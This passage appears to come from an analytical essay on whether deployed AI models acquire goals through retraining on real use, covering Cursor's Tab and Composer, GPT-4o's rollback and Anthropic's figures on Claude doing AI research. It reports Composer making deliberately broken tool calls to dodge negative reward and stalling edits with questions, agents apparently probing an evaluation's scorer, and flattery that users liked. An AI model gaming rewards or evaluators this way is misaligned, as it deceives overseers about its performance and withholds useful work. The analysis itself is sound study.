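Training therefore favours making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

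The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes measured over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that people would have rejected.

Cursor could have left the network unchanged and filtered its suggestions afterwards. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model with eleven inputs to score each situation, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. With such a filter, the network keeps producing bad suggestions and other software discards them. Cursor instead trains the network to produce fewer of them. Jain presumes that the network now contains some estimate of whether the user will accept a suggestion, but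 this is a guess about its inner workings. If it is right, Cursor's network contains a counterpart to Copilot's separate filter.

Tab's training method requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so each update needs fresh data. Cursor releases the new weights, collects people's responses and updates the model again. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. This process is much more like a rat learning a maze than ordinary fine-tuning is, because the results of the model's actions in use change what it does next. It corresponds to having the radio link on for part of every day in the earlier example of the rat whose reward centre sits on a shelf.

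There are still two differences from the rat. Thousands of people use copies of the model at once, and their responses go into a single update, so one programmer's rejections have almost no effect on the suggestions that programmer sees later. The training formula also treats the situations the model meets as given:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{s\sim P(s),\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

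Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action and *R* is the reward. The distribution *P*(*s*) doesn't depend on the weights θ, so in this form the training leaves out how a suggestion changes the code the model sees later. On Butlin's account, that makes Tab's task a bandit problem. Tab would learn by trial and error without having goals, except to the extent that the fuller reward for later suggestions gives it some.

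Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, is a better candidate for having goals, because it reads files, runs commands and acts on what it finds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor turns billions of tokens of use into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before release. It trains on real use mainly because users are harder to simulate than computers.

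In a comparison between groups of users, the retrained model's code edits stayed in people's projects 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Unlike the GPT-4o episode, this comparison had a control group, so it is better evidence that a change in training caused a change in results. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and they work for the company that sells the product.

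The speed of adaptation, which MacDermott and colleagues suggested measuring, varies widely in the companies' own figures.

| Response to results in use | Time | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tab's retraining | 1.5 to 2 hours per round | Weights |
| Composer's retraining | About 5 hours per round | Weights |
| New system prompt for GPT-4o | About 2 days after full release | Context |
| Rollback of GPT-4o | About 24 hours once begun | Whole set of weights replaced |
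| Major updates to GPT-4o | Five in about a year | Recipe and weights |

### Unwanted behaviour that pays

Retraining from use can reinforce unwanted behaviour, as controlled experiments with flawed rewards would suggest. Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, such as a command the software can't read. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer "figured out" that it could avoid a negative reward by deliberately making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail.

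The policy gradient can explain this without the model having figured anything out. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. Its ordinary attempts earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the simplest training method makes them less likely. Some of the lost probability goes to broken calls, which are never penalised themselves because they are missing from the data. On a task that the model gets right 80% of the time, the average is 0.6, so ordinary attempts become more likely and broken calls rarer. The network can therefore end up breaking its calls mainly where it tends to fail, even if nothing in it represents the reward. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures.

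Tab's silence comes about in much the same way. Showing nothing earns zero, so Tab learns to do it where a suggestion would probably earn less. Cursor counts the silence as good judgement and the broken calls as cheating. The training treats the two cases alike, so the difference lies in what Cursor's staff wanted. Calling a behaviour a cheat therefore refers to the developers' purposes, even when those purposes didn't produce it.

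Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do notice that it isn't helping. This is plausible for failures that inconvenience users, such as broken commands. But users are a poor check on failures they enjoy, as in OpenAI's trial, where they liked the flattering model.

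In these cases the network need not have been directed at the scoring itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident that July in which agents at OpenAI did seem to be directed at it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their conduct appeared aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

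### Selection by the market

Buyers and users also choose between models, which is the second of Chemla and Nefdt's two optimizations. The choice can leave a clear line of descent, in which one model is built from the weights of another. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, for instance, reports that Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, are both based on Kimi K2.5, whose weights a different company, Moonshot, had made public.

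This was possible because Moonshot published the weights under a licence, whereas an animal's offspring don't depend on one. A better model with secret weights would have left no such descendants, except perhaps through its outputs. Composer 2.5 also rivals leading models at programming for a fraction of their price, so customers may keep using it for a reason that has little to do with how it behaves.

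Customers also choose a model as a whole. If people keep using a chatbot because it writes good code, its habit of apologising persists too, even though the apologies did nothing to attract them. On the selected-effects theory, market selection would then give a function to the coding but not to the apologies. Sales figures alone can't show which trait attracted customers, because nobody compares sales of two models that differ only in whether they apologise.

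Users may not choose which version they get. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone within two days and then changed it back. People influenced the outcome by rating and complaining, rather than by switching to another version. This is closer to feedback on one product than to competition among many, so market selection among individual versions is weaker than the number of rival models suggests.

### Models that help to build their successors

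A deployed model can also help train the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company was delegating a growing share of its development work to its Claude models, though they could not yet build a successor entirely on their own. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

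The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which an AI system identifies a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

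Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. That is a serious weakness, because a model may overrate work that resembles its own, and a newer model might rate the same work differently from an older one. The company acknowledges the problem, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements. An error of a few points would hardly matter to a rise from 1% to 26%, but it would matter more if the standard for "leading" shifted over time.

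If the figures are roughly right, some of the foresight in the training pipeline now comes from networks with fixed weights. Suppose a developer asks Claude to find a better way to score honest answers. Claude proposes six reward signals, tests each on a small model and recommends one, and the developer uses that signal to train the next Claude. The network that did the testing is a deployed system, but it is also part of another network's training. If someone then says that a purpose belongs to the pipeline rather than the network, it is unclear which network and which training they mean.

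Anthropic writes that AI systems are helping to build the next version "of themselves", which is true only in a loose sense, because the weights that do the work don't change as a result and the successor is a different network. The two share a maker, a name, and perhaps data and code. If a model chose a bad reward signal, its successor would be worse for it but the model itself would not, much as a parent's mistakes in teaching affect the child. This differs from a rat correcting its own errors, and it doesn't by itself give the deployed network the second rung.

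A model's dispositions might still reach its successor without anybody choosing them, for instance if it writes slightly biased example answers and nobody notices. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is concerned rare faults could compound if models build their successors. It also reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software screened all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week, but only about 50 of these went to people. Automated checks therefore do much of the selecting among the agents' actions, though people wrote the standards and may see the results elsewhere.

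METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had some access to Anthropic's evidence and published two reviews in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this was to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So even people with access to the same private data can disagree about how far the automation of AI R&D has gone.

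*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence of this kind depends almost entirely on companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. Spending data wouldn't require a model to rate its own work, but it would show only how much of the work AI does, not which of its traits it passes on to the models it helps build. A company could test for this by having one team design the training of a small model without AI and another do it with Claude's help, then looking for traits of Claude in the second model that the first lacks.
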